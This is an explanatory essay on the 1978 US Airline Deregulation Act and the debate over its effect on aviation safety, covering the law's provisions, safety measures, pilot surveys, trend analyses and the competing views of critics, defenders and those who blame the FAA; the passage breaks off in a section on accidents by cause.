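# Whether airline deregulation in 1978 affected aviation safety

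## What the 1978 Act changed and what it left in place

The Airline Deregulation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on October 24, 1978, ended economic regulation of US airlines, meaning government control of fares, routes and entry into the business. It kept safety regulation, the government rules and inspections that cover aircraft, crews, maintenance and operations. Congress counted on safety regulation staying at full strength without economic regulation. People have argued since about whether it did, or whether flying became more dangerous than it needed to be as it became cheaper and more competitive.

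### Who ran what before 1978

Navasarkian (2022), in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation*, traces the regulatory system to a 1938 law that covered prices, routes and safety standards together. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt split this work between two agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) took economic regulation and accident investigation, while the Civil Aeronautics Administration ran air traffic control and handled most safety matters. In 1958 Congress made the Administration an independent agency and gave it the CAB's power to write safety rules. The agency says it became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when it joined the new Department of Transportation (DOT) in April 1967.

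The CAB's economic powers stayed outside the Department of Transportation. The Senate Government Operations Committee's *Establishing a Department of Transportation* (1966) had excluded them by name. Accident investigation went to a new body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). By 1978, the officials who approved fares and the officials who inspected aircraft had worked for different agencies for 38 years.

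An airline that wanted to fly between states needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" from the CAB, which meant persuading the Board that the public needed the service. It also needed permission to add or drop a city, or to merge. *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus 2023), a history of the FAA in the Carter years, cites a count by Carter's policy staff that about 80 new companies applied to start scheduled interstate service between 1950 and 1977, and the Board approved none of them. Fares were based on distance, so rivals on the same route charged the same price. Airlines competed instead on how often they flew and in what aircraft, which the Board had no power to control.

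The reformers' case was about price and waste. Airlines that flew only within Texas or California, outside the CAB's jurisdiction, charged much less than interstate carriers. Senator Edward Kennedy took up the subject in 1975, and Kennedy (1976), in *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*, reported ten days of hearings with 72 witnesses. John Robson, who became CAB chairman that year, came to think that ever tighter cost controls would turn the airlines into public utilities and that the only alternative was the market. As Kraus recounts, the Board endorsed deregulation a year after Robson's appointment. John Barnum, the first executive-branch witness for deregulation in 1975, recalled in a talk on FindLaw that coast-to-coast flights were leaving with 60 percent of their seats empty. Congress was about to spend billions on the bankrupt Penn Central railroad, he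 said, and did not want the same thing to happen with the airlines.

### How Congress took the CAB apart

The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (Public Law 95-504) phased out economic regulation of airlines in several parts, beginning with entry. Previously, a new service had to be *required* by the public convenience and necessity. The Act required only that it be *consistent with* the public convenience and necessity. Congress told the Board to presume that it was, so anyone who objected had to prove otherwise. Applicants still had to show that they were "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service.

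The Act created two ways to get a route that left almost nothing to the Board's judgment. First, in each year from 1979 to 1981, an existing airline could pick one new nonstop route and get it within 60 days unless the Board found the airline unfit. It could also protect one of its own routes each year from rivals using the same provision. Second, an applicant could claim a route that another airline held but did not fly. If the holder failed to run five round trips a week for at least 13 weeks out of 26, and no more than one other airline was serving the route, the Board had 15 days to give the route to the first applicant that could certify its aircraft and its ability to follow the rules.

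Congress set a band of permitted fares around July 1977 prices, which were adjusted for costs at least twice a year. From July 1979, the Board generally could not reject a fare as too high if it was no more than 5 percent above the adjusted level and the airline carried less than 70 percent of the route's passengers. Airlines could charge up to 50 percent below that level from the start, unless the Board judged the fare predatory. Kraus gives the permitted cut as 70 percent, but the figure in the statute is 50 percent, though the Board could widen the band by rule.

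The Board's power to judge whether the public needed a domestic passenger service lapsed on December 31, 1981, and its power over domestic fares lapsed on January 1, 1983. The Board closed on January 1, 1985, and DOT took over its remaining work, apart from a few tasks that went to the Postal Service. Two parts of the old economic law had no expiry date, and both bear on safety: the requirement that an airline be fit, and its duty to provide "safe and adequate service".

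### What Congress wrote about safety

The Act's declaration of policy listed ten factors that the Board had to weigh. The first was "the assignment and maintenance of safety as the highest priority in air commerce", the second was preventing any deterioration in established safety procedures, and the fourth was reliance on market forces. President Gerald Ford's earlier deregulation bill had also listed both competition and the "highest degree of safety" as aims (White House, 1975).

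Section 107 went further than the Act's declaration of policy, which was only loosely binding. The U.S. Congress stated in that section its intention that deregulation should "result in no diminution of the high standard of safety" that air travel had reached by 1978. Every January, starting in 1980, the Secretary of Transportation had to report on how the Act had affected safety in the past year and would affect it in the next. The report had to cover accidents, incidents and rule violations, the number of people the FAA needed for enforcement, changes in how airlines operated, and whether the rules still suited those changes. The Secretary then had to take whatever steps were necessary to maintain the standard. A separate, one-time review of the safety rules for every class of airline was due by July 1979.

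Congress set the benchmark for "no diminution" at the 1978 level of safety but did not say how to measure it. Flying had been getting safer for decades, so if the accident rate had stayed at its 1978 level, a Secretary could have reported that the promise was intact, and a critic could have fairly answered that passengers had lost the improvement they were due. Section 107 also provided no money and set no staffing numbers, although Congress asked the Secretary to recommend how many inspectors the FAA needed.

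The last safety clause concerns commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short scheduled routes. Large airlines could now leave small cities, so Congress guaranteed those cities a minimum level of service for ten years. Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act* outlines this guarantee. Small operators were the obvious replacements for the large airlines. The Act let airlines operate without a CAB certificate if all their passenger aircraft held fewer than 56 people. The limit under the CAB's own exemption had been 30 seats. In exchange, a commuter airline had to be fit and meet new FAA standards to serve a guaranteed city. Congress gave the FAA 180 days to write the standards and told it to make commuter flying as safe as large-airline flying "to the maximum feasible extent". The FAA was already rewriting its commuter rules and issued them that December.

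### The two permissions an airline still needs

Since the CAB closed, a new airline has had to satisfy two offices in turn. In the NTSB research report *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, Groff (2008) describes how each office works.

DOT first decides whether the airline is fit to operate. The airline must prove it has enough money to cover its startup costs plus a quarter of its first year's operating expenses. DOT also checks that at least two-thirds of the key people, including the president and the directors, are US citizens, that the managers have enough experience, and that their past conduct suggests they will obey the rules. A criminal record or unpaid court judgments can lead DOT to reject an application. The fitness finding never expires, but the airline has to stay fit. For the first five years it needs DOT's approval to add aircraft or routes, and after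 that DOT reviews it informally every three or four years.

After that finding, the airline applies to the FAA for a safety certificate. The FAA checks whether the company has the right equipment and can operate safely, then attaches operations specifications, which set out the terms on which it may fly. The certificate also places the airline under either Part 121, the stricter rules written for large aircraft, or Part 135, which covers small aircraft. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) gives the 1978 dividing line as 30 seats, which left nearly 90 percent of commuter travel under Part 135. In 1997 the line dropped to 10 seats, and almost all commuter travel moved to Part 121. Accident rates for Part 135 carriers before and after 1997 therefore cover quite different fleets.

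The two offices have separate duties but depend on each other. DOT's fitness analysts have no inspectors of their own, so they ask the FAA about an airline's safety record. FAA inspectors rely on DOT to verify the airline's finances.

Groff's example is Chalk's Ocean Airways, a seaplane line that lost an aircraft and all 20 people aboard off Miami in December 2005 when the right wing came off. Some time before the crash, a DOT analyst doing a routine fitness review had learned that Chalk's was canceling flights for maintenance and moving passengers to an operator with a lower level of authority, which the law forbids. The analyst worked on the economic side of regulation and had to rely on the FAA to judge what this meant for safety, so the analyst asked the FAA inspector whether there were other signs of trouble. Because of the inspector's answer, and because Chalk's might soon have a new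 owner, the analyst postponed a ruling. The FAA did not change its surveillance. The NTSB later blamed the crash on fatigue cracks that the airline had failed to find and repair properly, and on the FAA's failure to catch the defects in the airline's maintenance program.

### Why the two looked separable, and how one could still reach the other

Lawmakers had reasonable grounds for thinking that they could end economic regulation and leave safety regulation in place. The CAB handled economic regulation, and the FAA already handled safety separately. An FAA rule on engine inspections applies in the same way whether the CAB or the airline sets the fare. Low-fare airlines operating only within Texas or California had also flown for years under FAA safety rules without CAB regulation. *Aviation Safety* (1987), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), confirmed that deregulation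 had not altered the FAA's role. Congress restated the safety-first policy and extended it to foreign routes in the *International Air Transportation Competition Act of 1979* (1980).

Section 107 required a yearly report on possible harm to safety, which suggests that Congress was not completely confident deregulation would be safe. Safety rules set minimum standards, and airlines had often exceeded them. An airline's safety margin is the distance between how it operates and the point at which accidents become likely. Competition could reduce that margin without any airline breaking a rule.

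Savage's survey of worries about deregulation covers most of the ways it might make flying less safe. Most directly, an airline that is losing money may spend less on maintenance or training. Open entry also brings in companies with no experience of running an airline. When a large airline leaves a small city, its passengers may have to fly with a commuter operator instead, and Savage estimates that in the late 1970s commuter flying was at least six times as risky as flying on a large jet airline. Lower fares also lead to more flights, which crowd airports and raise the risk of collision.

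The remaining way deregulation could affect safety is through the regulator, because more airlines, changing faster, need more inspection. Kraus describes FAA administrator Langhorne Bond as caught between a workload that grew steeply after the Act and a president who wanted fewer federal employees. The FAA's full-time staff of all kinds fell by about 4 percent between September 1976 and September 1980, to 53,538.

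### How to measure the danger

A decade after the Act, a group of House members was concerned enough about safety to commission GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988), a report on how to measure the safety of individual airlines. The choice of measure matters in this debate because common measures can move in different directions over the same years.

Officially, an accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An incident is a hazardous event with none of these outcomes. Engineers tend to prefer measuring accidents per million departures because, as Savage notes, the great majority of crashes happen around takeoff and landing. However, this measure gives a collapsed landing gear the same weight as a crash that kills everyone aboard.

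Deaths per passenger-mile (usually per billion) measures loss of life and allows comparison with cars and trains. But it divides by distance, which has little to do with most of the danger in flying.

Death risk per flight avoids both problems. For each flight, take the share of passengers who die: 0 for nearly all flights, 1 for a crash with no survivors. Add up the shares and divide by the number of flights:

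death risk per flight = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Here x₁ is the share of passengers who die on the first flight, and N is the number of flights. If a million flights include one crash that kills everyone aboard and another that kills a quarter of those aboard, the sum is 1.25, and a passenger on a randomly chosen flight has a 1 in 800,000 risk of death. With shares instead of death counts, a crash does not look worse merely because the aircraft was large or full.

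To see the effect of distance, suppose an airline operates a million flights with 100 passengers on each, and one crash kills all 100. Then suppose it doubles the length of its flights and nothing else changes.

| | 500-mile trips | 1,000-mile trips |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger-miles | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| Deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths per billion passenger-miles | 2 | 1 |
| Death risk per flight | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

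If every trip doubled in length and each passenger who boarded faced the same danger as before, deaths per passenger-mile would halve. Savage reports that the average journey did lengthen, from 825 miles in 1978 to 990 by the mid-1990s, which would have cut deaths per passenger-mile by about 17 percent if all the risk lay in takeoff and landing. Accidents also became more survivable over a longer period. The average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers aboard in the 1950s and under 40 percent by the 1990s, which lowers deaths per passenger-mile and per boarding but does not change the accident rate.

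All three measures are limited because airline accidents are so rare that a run of good years proves little. Groff cautions that an airline without accidents is not necessarily safe. Researchers therefore also look at incidents, inspection results and maintenance spending, which may reveal a shrinking safety margin before a fatal accident.

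## Three views of what competition did to safety

By the mid-1980s, fatal airline crashes in the United States were rarer than before deregulation, yet nearly every pilot who answered a union survey said deregulation had harmed safety. The pilots could be right despite the crash record if airlines were using up a safety margin they had built earlier. Critics of the 1978 Act believed this was happening. Its defenders thought safety had held or improved, and some added that regulated airlines might have been providing more safety than passengers wanted. A third group thought the effect of deregulation on safety depended mostly on the FAA.

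Much of the public sided with the critics. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (1991) cites a 1987 Roper Organization poll in which 35 percent of people thought the government regulated airlines too little, up from 16 percent three years earlier. A 1987 Los Angeles Times editorial, *No Compromise on Airline Safety*, warned the industry that regulation would return sooner or later if passengers could get no other assurance that airlines put safety before profit.

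### Competition wore the safety margin down

The critics' best-known book was *Blind Trust* (1986) by John Nance, an airline pilot. *Crashing for Dollars?*, a hostile review in *Reason*, summarized Nance's premise that safety costs money and airlines have to control costs to make a profit, so their managers always feel some pressure to skimp. They had to worry about costs much more after 1978 than they had under the CAB.

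Accidents had not risen since deregulation, but Nance argued that this was because safety builds up and runs down slowly. Moses and Savage (1988) describe the idea in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, their summary of a 1987 conference at Northwestern University. On this account, airlines did more than the FAA required before 1978. They hired highly qualified people, trained them throughout their careers, replaced aircraft early and maintained the rest carefully. This spending protects passengers for years after it stops, since an airline that cut its training in 1983 still had the captains it had trained in 1975. The accident rate could therefore keep falling while the protection weakened. The critics thought that traffic growth was also eroding the protection government provided through airports, radar and air traffic controllers. Nance stated his conclusion in the title of his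 conference paper, *Economic Deregulation's Unintended but Inevitable Impact on Airline Safety* (1988).

This is why accident counts did not persuade the critics. John Lauber of the NTSB compared the problem to economic forecasting, in which economists do not rely on the unemployment rate alone but also watch indicators that change earlier.

A good accident record can't count against the argument unless someone says how long the stock of safety lasts. In 1988 Moses and Savage thought that nobody could yet accept or reject the argument, because the data to test it did not exist. A decade later Savage questioned the concept of a margin of safety, though he could readily accept a delay between cuts in maintenance or training and a rise in accidents. Such a delay might explain the good record of the 1980s, but it cannot explain that of the four decades since, because the crews and aircraft of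 1978 retired long ago.

Critics also argued that customers would not punish an airline for cutting back on safety, because they could not tell that it had. Moses and Savage (1990) set out the economics in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*. A traveler can compare fares and timetables in a few minutes, but the only definite information about an airline's safety is its crashes, which are so rare that they look random. When buyers cannot tell a careful seller from a careless one, the careless one can charge the same price and spend less. Passengers notice right away when an airline cuts meals, but probably nobody outside the company ever learns that it has put off a repair. Critics therefore expected airlines to cut maintenance and training first.

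Moses and Savage considered the theory inconclusive. People may overestimate the danger of flying and so demand more safety than they would if they knew the odds. A new airline may also spend heavily on safety to build a good reputation.

### What pilots reported in 1986

*The Effect of Airline Pilot Characteristics on Perceptions of Job Safety Risks* (Moses and Savage, 1989) reports the results of a survey of pilots, who can see some of what passengers cannot. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union whose 28,000 members included 85 percent of the pilots flying large commercial aircraft, had a market research firm mail the 110-question survey to its members in June 1986. About 35 percent replied.

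| What the pilots reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Frequent pressure to fly with faults that should ground the aircraft | 10% |
| Occasional pressure of the same kind | 40% |
| Too many postponed repairs on the aircraft they flew | about half |
| A decline in the airworthiness of their aircraft | 49% |
| Inadequate initial training at their airline | 29% |
| Deregulation had "greatly" harmed safety | 54% |
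| Deregulation had "somewhat" harmed safety | 44% |

The first two rows refer to the Minimum Equipment List, which specifies what equipment may be out of order when an aircraft flies. So half the pilots had felt pressure to break a safety rule, and one in ten had felt it often. Pilots could choose more than one cause for the decline in safety. Nearly 70 percent blamed financial pressure on airlines, 60 percent blamed the FAA and 40 percent blamed inexperienced managers.

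Moses and Savage then asked whether the worried pilots worked for the airlines in financial trouble. They sorted 1,474 replies, the source of the table's last four rows, into 40 groups by airline and rank. For each group, they compared the share of worried pilots with the number of years from 1980 to 1985 in which the airline had lost money, allowing for the airline's size, its accident record and the pilots' experience. Each extra year of losses was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of pilots who thought their aircraft had become less airworthy, 5.5 points in the share who found initial training inadequate, and 2.7 points in the share who thought deregulation had greatly harmed safety.

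These large differences fit Nance's account better than anything in the accident figures does. But they are based on opinions, and the union pilots who held them had reason to want the Act discredited. Since deregulation, their pay had grown more slowly, new hires often started on a lower scale, and airlines without union pilots had entered the business. Two-thirds of the members did not reply, and those who did may have been angrier than the rest. The union also paid part of the cost of the analysis.

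Moses and Savage point out that a grudge shared by all pilots would not explain why pilots at some airlines worried more than pilots at others. But the grudge may have been stronger at some airlines. Airlines that lost money asked their crews for pay cuts, and a pilot in a bitter pay dispute may judge the maintenance more harshly. Two large airlines with recent disputes did badly in the survey, although another with a long history of labor trouble did best.

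Pilots' fear of midair collisions was unrelated to their airline's finances, so pilots at loss-making airlines were not simply gloomier about everything. But anger at their employer could also explain this pattern, because the government runs air traffic control, while the airline runs maintenance and training. The survey is good evidence that pilots at struggling airlines distrusted their maintenance, but other data are needed to determine whether they were right.

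### The critics since then

Paul Dempsey, a lawyer who wrote for the Economic Policy Institute in 1990, argued that price competition had strained the airlines' finances and that the strain had damaged safety. He relied heavily on the FAA's count of near collisions in the air, which rose from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987. McKenzie, an economist who disagreed, replied that Dempsey had started from a low point. The count had fallen by 45 percent in the two years before 1982, and by 1990 it was down to 456, below the 504 of 1978. The count is also weak evidence for either side because it depends on pilots' willingness to report. When the FAA stopped granting immunity to people who reported near collisions, the count fell by 83 percent in a single year.

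William McGee, a former airline employee who is now a senior fellow at the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, accepts that flying has never been safer but argues that deregulation deserves none of the credit. He reads Boeing's figures as showing that the largest improvement came between 1959 and 1963, when fatal accidents fell from more than 40 per million departures to about 2, and he attributes the gains to technology. He thinks those gains have masked a weakening of safeguards under competition, chiefly because airlines now send maintenance abroad and press for weaker pilot standards. In a later essay, he writes that airlines have maintenance done in countries such as El Salvador and China by technicians who cannot legally be called mechanics, under looser rules on licensing, background checks and drug testing.

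This version does not depend on a stock of safety left over from the 1970s, so it has held up better over time than Nance's. But if technology can hide a loss of care for more than forty years, the loss may be small. McGee also overstates the contrast when he writes that airlines under the CAB had "absolutely no incentive" to cut corners. As Moses and Savage explain, the CAB based fare adjustments on the industry's average results and did not guarantee any one airline a profit. An airline that spent less than average on maintenance kept the difference, and some airlines lost money throughout.

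Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wrote proposals with McGee that would end the outsourcing of maintenance to foreign shops. They do not want to restore the CAB's full control of prices and capacity. On his own, Sitaraman has argued mainly that deregulation made the industry unstable. In *Written Testimony of Ganesh Sitaraman*, Sitaraman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that deregulation had brought cycles of boom and bust, bankruptcies and bailouts, but he did not say that accidents had become more common. After Spirit Airlines closed in May 2026, Sitaraman (2026) likened the industry to a public utility in *How to Think About Spirit’s Failure—and the Airline Crisis*. His testimony supports the first step of Nance's argument, that competition leaves airlines short of money. The second step, that a shortage of money makes airlines unsafe, needs separate evidence.

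### Safety held, or airlines had been buying too much of it

McKenzie and Shughart, two defenders of deregulation, wrote in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* (1987) that they had expected to find that it caused deaths. They studied all fatalities on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986 and detected no effect.

They thought that, with the safety rules unchanged, deregulation could affect safety only indirectly, through crowded airports or through airlines that traded a little safety for a lower price. FAA rules limited that trade, they said, as long as the FAA did its job.

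Airlines have reasons to stay well above the minimum safety standards, since a crash drives away passengers and lowers the share price. McKenzie added in 1991 that the CAB used to help airlines in financial trouble, so its closure made bankruptcy a real threat and gave owners more to lose from carelessness. Other economists have argued that owners already close to bankruptcy have less to lose. McKenzie also thought deregulation might have made airlines more careful, because airlines that could not compete on price had competed on things passengers notice, such as meals and films, and may have neglected safety. In 1987 he and Shughart had guessed the opposite, that airlines unable to cut fares would compete on their safety records too, and nobody has shown which guess is right.

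Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston, economists who wrote on deregulation for the Brookings Institution, studied what insurers charged airlines. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the danger, so they have a motive to watch airlines closely. McKenzie reports that Morrison and Winston found insurance rates were 22 percent lower than they would have been without deregulation, and concluded that insurers thought it had made flying safer. Moses and Savage conclude from the same research only that premiums showed no sign of harm. They also note that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record. Premiums set this way could fail to reflect the risk from a few careless airlines.

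Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the CAB in the run-up to the Act, made a different kind of argument. He started with how airlines competed when fares were fixed, which Stout (2026), in *Written Testimony of Kristian Stout*, described to a House subcommittee as "capacity wars" and "lounge wars". The cost of this competition used up the airlines' profits, so they asked the CAB for higher fares. The CAB nearly always agreed, and another round began. In a 1988 paper, Kahn concluded that regulation had produced too much quality, or had produced it wastefully.

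His evidence came from things like how often airlines flew. Moses and Savage extended the argument to safety, suggesting that airlines that oversupplied flights may also have oversupplied maintenance bases and mechanics. If so, a competitive airline would cut back, and accidents might rise a little, but the public could still be better off overall.

That sounds callous until one puts numbers in. People accept small risks for money and convenience all the time, for instance when they drive somewhere they could have reached more safely by train. Economists use choices of this kind to estimate how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, and express the answer as a value per life saved. A passenger gains from a cheaper and slightly riskier flight if

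fare saving > extra risk of death × value of a life

Savage placed a value of $4 million per life toward the top of the range in the 1990s. At that value, if a ticket costs $20 less but the flight carries an extra 1 in 10 million chance of death, the added risk offsets 40 cents of the saving, and the passenger is $19.60 better off. The risk would have to rise by 1 in 200,000 to cancel the saving. Regulation that allows airlines to offer only the safer, more expensive flight in effect denies the passenger this gain.

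The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that passengers know about the extra risk and have agreed to it. If passengers cannot see safety, as the critics say and as Moses and Savage largely accept, an airline has no reason to stop cutting it where passengers would want it to stop. Passengers who would rather pay for the old standard may find that no airline offers it, and people living under the flight path bear the added risk without benefiting from lower fares. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the law, because Congress promised "no diminution" of safety, which would rule out even an efficient one. Kahn's argument does show that a slight rise in risk, if someone found one, would not by itself prove that deregulation was a mistake.

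Sitaraman draws on the same 1988 paper for the other side, because Kahn also listed what had surprised him about deregulation, including how far the quality of service had fallen. A defender can call that decline the removal of waste, while a critic sees it as a warning about what else airlines may have cut.

Defenders of deregulation got their most official support from the Aviation Safety Commission, which Congress set up in 1986. Many members of Congress expected it to document a decline in safety. In a 1987 interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Flying is still safe, panel chief asserts*, its chairman, the businessman Jack Albertine, said that the system was incredibly safe but that there were too few deaths to tell whether it was becoming less so. A year later the Commission concluded that flying in the United States had never been safer. *Two Cheers for the Aviation Safety Commission*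 (1988) summarizes its findings for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favored deregulation. Comparing the nine years after deregulation with the nine before, the Commission found that accidents from equipment failure had fallen by 67 percent for jet airlines and 71 percent for commuter airlines, more than other kinds of accident. If airlines were skimping on maintenance, one would expect it to show first in equipment failures.

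The Commission also looked for a shrinking safety margin and found no reliable sign of one. The FAA's count of near collisions had gone up, but a separate count by NASA had gone down over four years. Pilot and controller errors had not clearly worsened either.

This is a serious reply to Nance, but it doesn't fully refute him. Moses and Savage note that the latest twin-engine jets need much less maintenance than earlier models. With better machines, equipment failures could fall even if mechanics became less careful.

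### It depends on the regulator

The same Commission thought that the greatest threat to air safety was the FAA, which had been built for a stable industry and now oversaw a fast-changing one. It proposed replacing the FAA with an independent authority funded by user fees and exempt from federal hiring and purchasing rules. A separate director would have the final say on safety. Although the Commission was the defenders' best source, its view on this point was close to the third group's.

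Moses and Savage gave that group its theory. In their 1990 paper the level of safety, S, depends on three things:

S = f(E, B, C)

E stands for the economic incentives that airlines face, B for the government's standards, inspections and penalties, and C for infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changed E, and with more airlines and more flights B and C should have changed as well. Call safety before deregulation S₁ and safety afterward S₂. Let S* be the safety that the country would have had after deregulation if government had adjusted B and C properly. Then

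S₁ − S₂ = (S₁ − S*) + (S* − S₂)

The first bracket is the safety lost to competition itself. The second is the safety lost because government failed to keep up, which Moses and Savage say is no criticism of deregulation. Suppose safety scores 100 before and after deregulation but would have reached 105 with proper oversight. Passengers have lost 5 points, but a defender of deregulation who sees a flat accident record may conclude that nothing happened. A critic who blamed competition for the loss would also be wrong, because it came from inadequate oversight.

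Several observers close to the FAA thought the second loss was a real danger. In October 1987 GAO told Congress that the FAA had neither kept its safety standards current nor used its inspections to make sure airlines followed them. John Kern, writing about FAA inspections for the Northwestern conference, conceded that routine checks on existing airlines were "mostly left undone" while the agency was busy certifying new ones. Lauber listed five crashes that adequate checks on pilot training might have prevented, one by the jet airline Air Florida and four by commuter airlines.

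Two other economists provided some of the statistical evidence for this view. Savage reports that Nancy Rose of MIT found no break in the accident trend after 1978, but did find that smaller airlines had more accidents when profits were poor. That pattern is a reason to inspect some airlines more closely than others, but it gives Congress little reason to bring back fare control. Clinton Oster of Indiana University, working with Kurt Zorn, studied commuter airlines, which became much safer in the decade after the FAA tightened their rules in 1978. This looks like a success for oversight, although Savage attributes more of the improvement to larger aircraft with better engines.

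Mary Schiavo was a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the official who audits its agencies. She had clashed in public with the heads of the department and the FAA after a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed near Miami in 1996. Her book *Flying Blind, Flying Safe* (1997) described inexperienced new airlines and sloppy maintenance, much as Nance had. Savage noted that Nance blamed deregulation, while Schiavo blamed the FAA for not doing the work the law required of it. She alleged that the agency's legal duty to promote aviation, which it lost only after the ValuJet crash, had made it far too friendly with the airlines.

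This view separates the effects of competition too sharply from the failures of government. Moses and Savage themselves note that governments keen on deregulation, as Carter's was, often want to spend less too. If the two policies usually come together, a country that chooses open competition will also tend to get weak oversight, and critics may fairly blame both policies for the damage.

The three views lead to different policies. A critic in the 1980s might have wanted to restore some control over fares and entry. McKenzie wanted to deregulate airports and air traffic control as well. The third group would leave fares alone and spend money on inspectors, controllers and runways.

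### Where the three part

Several of these disagreements are about facts, which evidence can at least narrow.

1. Did the accident record change course after 1978? Both sides accept that flying became safer. They disagree about whether it would have improved faster without deregulation.
2. Does the market punish unsafe airlines? Defenders need it to. Otherwise, when passengers cannot see safety, only the FAA and an airline's own conscience stand in the way of a skipped repair.
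3. Does financial pressure make an airline less safe? If it does not, Nance's argument fails at its central step, and the pilots at loss-making airlines were mistaken.
4. Were new airlines more dangerous than established carriers? Open entry was the purpose of the Act, so harm from this source would be hard to blame on anything else.
5. Did replacing jets with commuter aircraft raise the risk for people in small cities? Even economists friendly to deregulation thought that it had, and the argument is over how much.
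6. Did inspectors keep up with the new airlines, and with the maintenance that airlines contract out? The third group's case depends on this more than on anything else.
7. Did crowded hubs and a shortage of controllers add danger? Pilots feared midair collisions most, though the controllers' strike of 1981 makes it hard to separate the effects of deregulation.
8. How many road deaths did cheaper fares prevent? Driving is so much more dangerous than flying that a modest shift from cars to aircraft could outweigh every loss the critics suspect in the air.

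## Whether the accident record changed course after 1978

Flying had been getting safer for decades before the Act, so simply comparing accident rates before and after 1978 would make almost any law passed that year seem to have improved safety. A fairer method is to compare the later rates with those expected if the earlier trend had continued. Economists did this in several ways in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Most of their results support the defenders of deregulation and one supports the critics, but there were too few accidents to reveal a modest effect in either direction.

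### Looking for a break in the trend

Nancy Rose's test is the simplest. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, took the accidents of Part 121 carriers on scheduled flights from 1955 to 1986 and fitted this equation:

ln(accident rate) = β₀ + β₁ × TIME + β₂ × DEREG

TIME counts the years, and DEREG is 0 before 1978 and 1 from then on. The equation uses the logarithm because when a rate falls by the same percentage every year, its logarithm follows a straight line, here with slope β₁. If deregulation shifted that line, β₂ will differ from zero. A β₂ of 0.1, for example, would put the accident rate roughly 10 percent above the trend.

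Rose found that accidents per departure fell by 6.4 percent a year over the whole period, with a standard error of 0.6 points. After deregulation, the number of accidents, accidents per departure and the number of fatal accidents were all below the trend, but only the gap in the number of accidents, about 30 percent, was statistically significant.

Congress phased deregulation in over several years and Nance expected the harm to build up slowly, so neither side quite expected a sudden shift in 1978. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) therefore also let the trend line bend gradually after deregulation, and added data through 1990. Neither the shift nor the bend differed significantly from zero. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler ran a similar test in 1990 on deaths per passenger-mile and found no break. Savage repeated both studies with data through 1996 and got the same result.

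Rose cautioned that accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, and that four years were too few to tell whether this was bad luck or a real increase in danger. She also doubted that an effect that took ten years to appear should count against deregulation. Nance's followers could reply that a delay of about ten years is to be expected if airlines were using up safety they had built up earlier.

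### Savage's less comfortable result

In another test, Savage fitted a trend to the years from 1960 to 1978 alone, extended it to the mid-1990s and compared it with the actual record. Deaths per passenger-mile stayed on the extended line until 1994, when a series of five crashes began, each killing everyone or nearly everyone aboard. Accidents per departure leveled off after 1978 and ended up far above the line. They had fallen by 5.6 percent a year in the 1960s and 8.2 percent a year in the 1970s, but by only 2.1 percent a year in the 1980s, and they rose slightly in the 1990s. A decline of 7 percent a year would have brought the rate down to about a quarter of its 1978 level by 1996.

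The two measures give different results partly because longer flights and more survivable accidents lower only deaths per passenger-mile. The official definition of an accident also covers many events that are nothing like a crash. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, who sorted accidents by cause, found that more than a quarter of those on established carriers in the 1970s were turbulence injuries to passengers not wearing seat belts. In another accident in their data, a passenger tripped over a baby bottle in the aisle. If events like these continue while crashes become rarer, the accident rate can stay flat as flying gets safer.

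This doesn't explain the whole plateau, because fatal accidents per departure did not fall in the 1980s either. But Rose cites estimates by Barnett and Higgins that the risk of death per flight on domestic jets fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, though they thought it would have fallen further without the new airlines. Passengers also changed planes more often as airlines built hubs, which Rose estimates raised the number of flights per trip by about 4 percent. That would reduce a 54 percent fall in accidents per flight to a 52 percent fall per trip.

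The choice of years probably explains much of why Savage's regressions found no break while his extended trend line shows a wide gap. Rose's data begin in 1955, and accidents per departure hardly fell during the 1950s, so the long-run trend is gentler than one that starts in 1960, as jets were coming into service. In a regression on the whole period, the later years also affect the slope. Savage's line extends 19 years of unusually fast progress for almost as long again, and he gives no margin of error.

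### Technology or deregulation

Even if the plateau was real, deregulation may not have caused it. Savage credits the rapid gains of the 1960s to jets and better air traffic control. In 1996 the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the main jets in the domestic fleet, and controllers were using 1980 technology. To blame deregulation, critics would have to show that it held technology back, which Savage considers speculative. The older jets were so successful that airlines might well have kept them even with regulated profits. Fuel also became cheaper after 1980, which weakened the case for replacing them with or without regulation. The FAA had trouble modernizing air traffic control, but traffic growth should have brought more money into the trust fund for that work.

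The critics' argument about fleets has become a little stronger since the 1990s, when people in aviation still disagreed about whether the newest jets were any safer than their predecessors. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* now gives the latest generation a rate of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus sells these aircraft, and the airlines that can afford them may be safer for other reasons. But if newer jets are much safer, an airline too short of money to replace its fleet is giving up some safety. Critics who blame deregulation for that would also need evidence that airlines would have bought new jets sooner under regulation.

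### Accidents by cause

If competition had made airlines careless, equipment failures and crew errors should have made up a larger share of accidents. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, tested this on domestic scheduled flights from 1970 to 1985. They classified each accident by the event that set it off, using the same rules throughout. Unlike the NTSB, they rarely blamed the pilot for an accident in which weather had played a significant part.

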